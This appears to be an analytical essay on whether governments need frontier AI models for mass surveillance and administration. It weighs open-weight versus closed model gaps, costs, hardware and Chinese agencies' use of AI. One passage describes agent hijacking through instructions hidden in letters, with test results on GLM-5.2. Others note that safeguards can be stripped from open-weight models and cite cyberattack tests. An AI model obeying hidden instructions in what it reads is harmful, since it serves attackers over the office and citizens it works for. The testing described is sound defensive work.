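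Suppose 1 percent of people would refuse an order to repress opponents. In a force of 1,000, about ten would refuse, and the ruler would lose 1 percent of his capacity. If ten people could do the same work with AI, there would be a 90 percent chance that none refused, but each refusal would remove a tenth of his capacity. His average loss is the same in both cases, but the small group is more attractive to him because he can vet ten people far more carefully than 1,000 and pay each of them far more. If vetting cut the share of refusers to one in 1,000, the chance that all ten obeyed would rise to 99 percent.

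This calculation assumes that the ten are interchangeable, but if only one engineer can repair a system, that engineer can stop all of it. Forethought sees AI researchers' high salaries as a sign of their bargaining power and suggests that they organise around agreed limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google have already filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The Pentagon expanded its work with both companies anyway. Researchers' bargaining power will also shrink if AI takes over more of their work.

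A small group can threaten a ruler in ways that a large staff cannot. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. Engineers or commanders who control an obedient AI workforce could turn it against the ruler, and it would be no more likely to refuse their orders than his. He could protect himself by dividing control between rival teams, as many dictators have divided their security services, but he would then have to trust more people.

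Democracies could divide control for the opposite purpose. Forethought proposes requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. If five officials must all approve an operation, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing an illegal one, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will refuse. But if the leader appoints all five and can dismiss them, they are all likely to approve.

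## Whether frontier models are needed

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other American companies. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026, Patel argues that a government will soon be able to manage without any of them. His argument has four premises:

1. Surveillance is limited mainly by labour. The US government can already obtain much of the data, but no agency has enough people to watch every camera, compare every transaction and read every message.
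2. The work is simple. A model only has to be able to take notes on what a camera shows.
3. Open-weight models will soon be good enough. Patel expects the best closed models of early 2027 to make mass surveillance possible, and open-weight models to match them by late 2027 or 2028.
4. Any given level of ability gets about ten times cheaper each year.

If he is right, companies that refuse to help can delay mass surveillance but not prevent it. Patel adds that competition between AI companies doesn't protect the public either, because a government needs only one willing supplier or one model it can download.

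### Is the work short of labour, and is it simple?

AI can make up for a shortage of people to do the watching and reading, but not for a shortage of evidence or officers. Lopez and Ottinger think China's Ethnic Unity Law is so broad that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce it. But the law also forbids parents to give their children ideas that are "not conducive to" ethnic unity. A conversation at dinner usually leaves no record for a model to read, and if a neighbour reports it, an officer still has to visit the family.

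Patel's claim that the work is simple holds for describing a picture, sorting posts or summarising a file, but not for auditing a large company or judging an asylum claim. Better models would help little with some other tasks, either because the necessary information doesn't exist, as when police try to predict a burglary, or because the task requires a physical body. Frontier models therefore matter most where the information is available and success depends on reasoning well about it.

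Open-weight models vary in size and cost. When models had to write tax software, the large open-weight Kimi K3 did almost as well as GPT-6, while a small open-weight model failed completely.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open-weight ones. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model released in June and found it similar to an American model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more specialised comparisons.

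| Ability | Model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | Best open-weight models, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

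These figures depend partly on the method. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its capability index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take almost seven months. DeepSeek puts its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

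The choice of test matters even more. On a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI built a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, and many governments need their old programs rewritten. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent and the best American model scored 80 percent. The private test may be a fairer comparison because developers can't train on it. The gap may also be wider because the test is harder, since scores on easy tests bunch together near the top.

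It is unclear whether the gap will last. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from its 2025 level of six to ten months, while Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly. CFR suggests that it may widen further as American companies use AI to speed up their own research. After a joint investigation, the US House committees on Homeland Security and the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, American companies could widen the gap by preventing that extraction. The committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This would affect other governments more than China's own, though nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

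For a task with a fixed standard, the frontier's lead matters only briefly. If a frontier model becomes good enough to sort benefit letters today, an open-weight model seven months behind will be good enough in seven months. A supplier's refusal would therefore delay a government by less than a year, as Patel expects. The developer's safeguards would add little to the delay, since the House committees say users can strip them from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

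### Prices, model sizes and hardware

Prices fall quickly, but not at a steady rate. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens of output in early 2023 and that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was about 15 times cheaper, or roughly a fourfold fall each year. GPT-4.1 was also the better model, so the price of GPT-4's level of ability must have fallen faster. A March 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. Patel's tenfold is near the low end of that range, but the fastest falls were recent and may not continue. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices up.

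A cheap model can also use more tokens to do the same job:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five, but its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it, so an agency has to measure the cost on its own cases.

The models needed for a given level of ability are also getting smaller. Puri examined over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 percent on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best of these models reached 52 percent, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such tests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

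The hardware a government needs depends first on whether the model fits into memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes apiece. A police station could run the smaller model, and a ministry could run the larger one.

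National use also requires enough chips to keep up with the data:

chips = tokens per second to process / tokens per second per chip

Suppose one chip reads 10,000 tokens a second. At Patel's price of $0.10 per million tokens, it would earn $3.60 an hour, a plausible rent for such a chip. In a country of 50 million people who each send 40 messages of 50 tokens a day, reading every message would take about 116 chips, or a few hundred to handle busy hours. Watching the footage from every American camera would take a million chips on Patel's assumptions. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would use as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

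Almost any government could afford to have AI read its citizens' messages, if it had access to them, but only a few could afford to have it watch every camera. A government that no longer needs an AI company may still need a chipmaker, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips. The laptop and desktop chips that can run small models are much harder to restrict.

### What Chinese agencies are running

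China is the best test of Patel's conclusion, because its agencies have adopted AI widely without the best models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Ryan and colleagues identify the Chinese company iFlyTek as a major supplier of systems based on language models to the police, courts and prisons. The central government is also pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences. In February 2025, officials in Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's open-weight model, for work such as drafting and checking documents. The officials said these had cut document review time by 90 percent.

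*Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025) describes City Brain, a system that the technology company Alibaba introduced in Hangzhou in 2016, years before capable language models existed. It can alert the police to a protest, show them where their nearest vehicles are and suggest how to respond. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that Chinese military and security researchers have also adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this.

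Chinese agencies don't depend on any one supplier. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover government use, recommend no particular model or provider.

All this is good evidence that agencies will adopt models that are behind the frontier, but it doesn't show how well the models work. The Futian officials were assessing their own project, and some of the boldest claims come from vendors. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* describes an executive telling police officers that his company's software could decipher more than 200 Chinese dialects and minority languages. Even if the software can transcribe them, a model still has to understand the transcript, and most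 commercial models do this badly in languages such as Uyghur.

In Weber's forecast, AI agents telephone activists after a protest to warn them, or question suspects and listen for signs of repentance. He expects that officers will have to confirm the agents' actions, but thinks most would simply click to approve them. None of this would require a frontier model if the aim were only to frighten people. Telling whether a suspect was lying would be much harder for any model.

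### Where frontier capability still matters

The case for frontier models is strongest in long investigations, because a detective has to keep deciding what to look for next and errors add up. Over 50 steps, a drop in reliability from 99 to 98 percent per step cuts the chance of success from 61 to 36 percent. A government with the less reliable model would reach 61 percent if it waited seven months, but an agency pursuing a spy or a corrupt minister may not be able to wait.

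Coordinating many agents multiplies errors in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 agents each report 20 findings about a criminal network. The agent that combines them must handle 400 false findings if 98 percent are correct, and 2,000 if 90 percent are. A government could reduce its dependence on frontier models by using one only to coordinate and cheap models for everything else. But the coordinator's work would reveal the purpose of the whole operation, so coordination is also the task that a supplier, or the model itself, would be most likely to refuse.

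Unusual cases matter more as a government tries to remove its last officials. Suppose an open-weight model can safely close 95 percent of a million cases and a frontier model 98 percent. With the open-weight model, officials have to handle 50,000 cases instead of 20,000, which the government may accept. A government that wanted no officials would have to let the model decide the remaining cases too, so it would have much more reason to want the best model available.

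A state that puts its files and powers into one AI system makes that system a more valuable target. How well the state can defend it depends on what tools attackers have. In CAISI's test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the milestones and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57 percent. About two weeks later, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

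That lead doesn't last long. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that the newest model from GLM's maker could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But the leading models had improved further by then, and five months is a long time to be exposed to a foreign intelligence service. Ordinary precautions still help, such as repairing known flaws quickly and keeping sensitive systems off the internet.

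Unlike older software, an AI official may also follow instructions that somebody has hidden in a letter or email, an attack known as agent hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This matters in any office that reads mail from the public, because a benefit claimant or tax evader can keep trying until something works.

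### Why relative capability matters at home

Citizens, companies and rival officials can download the same models as the government, so a task that at first only requires meeting a fixed standard can become a contest. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026 (Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). The country's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that hostile forces were using AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation "at low cost and in large quantities". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin 2026) reports that Chen also named two American frontier models as signs of a coming age of "AI versus AI" in cybersecurity. The concern is credible, although a security minister has reason to exaggerate threats.

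A censor needs a more accurate filter when people use AI to write more forbidden messages. Suppose people post 10,000 such messages a day and the filter misses 2 percent, so 200 get through. If AI helps them post a million differently worded messages a day, the same filter lets 20,000 through. To keep the number at 200, the censor has to cut the miss rate to 0.02 percent.

The same thing can happen in tax audits, where the company under investigation has its own AI, and in benefit offices, where AI agents can flood staff with submissions. Officials can also use AI against their superiors. A governor who once sent the central government a few inflated figures could now generate thousands of matching invoices and inspection reports to support them, and the central government would need a model good enough to detect the forgery.

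Patel replies that AI gives everyone more leverage over the assets and authority they already have, and a government starts with a monopoly on violence. It also has data that citizens lack and can change the rules, so giving both sides equally capable models does not make them equal. For example, a government office can charge a fee to read an objection, however well a citizen's AI has written it. If an activist's AI rewords a post a thousand times, the government can require the platform to verify every user's identity and then arrest the person behind the account.

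This reply is persuasive when a government faces ordinary citizens at home. It is weaker when the threat is foreign hackers, whom the government usually can't arrest. In South Korea, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to the House committees. The reply is weaker still when the threat is a ruler's own commanders and ministers, because they also control data and armed men. A ruler therefore has more reason to want a frontier model to protect himself from other states and his own insiders than to watch the public.

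### Capability and deployment

A model passes the capability threshold for a task when it can do the task well enough. An agency passes the deployment threshold when it has the data, the connections between its systems, the maintenance and the trained staff to use the model. If the agency can prepare while it waits for a better model, then:

date of use = the later of (date the model is good enough, date the agency is ready)

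Suppose a frontier model is good enough now, an open-weight model will be good enough in seven months, and the agency needs three years to connect its databases. Access to the frontier model would not let the agency start using the system any sooner.

Falling computing prices also have a limited effect, because computing is only part of a project's cost. If a project spends $100 million a year, including $20 million on computing, a tenfold fall in computing prices cuts the total to $82 million. Another tenfold fall saves only $1.8 million more.

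Running a downloaded model takes skilled people. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation that runs the model itself must also control access, keep logs, monitor use and test for weaknesses. Getting full performance from the model can be difficult too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on maths when CAISI tested it without instructions supplied by the developer. CAISI also repeated some of the developer's tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. A small agency might run a badly configured model for years without noticing.

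In rich states, deployment usually limits routine work more than model capability does. The models are good enough for many letters and simple cases, but the records are in old systems, and the law may require a person to decide. Agencies may also lack the IT staff to modernise, as the IRS did after its job cuts. Capability is still the main limit for complex audits and contested cases, even in a country like Denmark with excellent records. China has plenty of engineers and models, but its platforms still have to work around the fragmented bureaucracy that Mei and Rinaldi describe.

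For most tasks in poor states, deploying a model is harder than obtaining one. A free model doesn't come with a population register, reliable electricity or engineers, and it can't check a shopkeeper's income if nobody has recorded his sales. Surveillance is a partial exception, because cameras and phones create their own records. A government without the staff to build a surveillance system can also buy one. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and Alibaba exported City Brain to Kuala Lumpur in 2018. A poor state may therefore be able to monitor its capital long before it can tax most of the people who live there, though it would depend on the foreign seller for repairs and updates.
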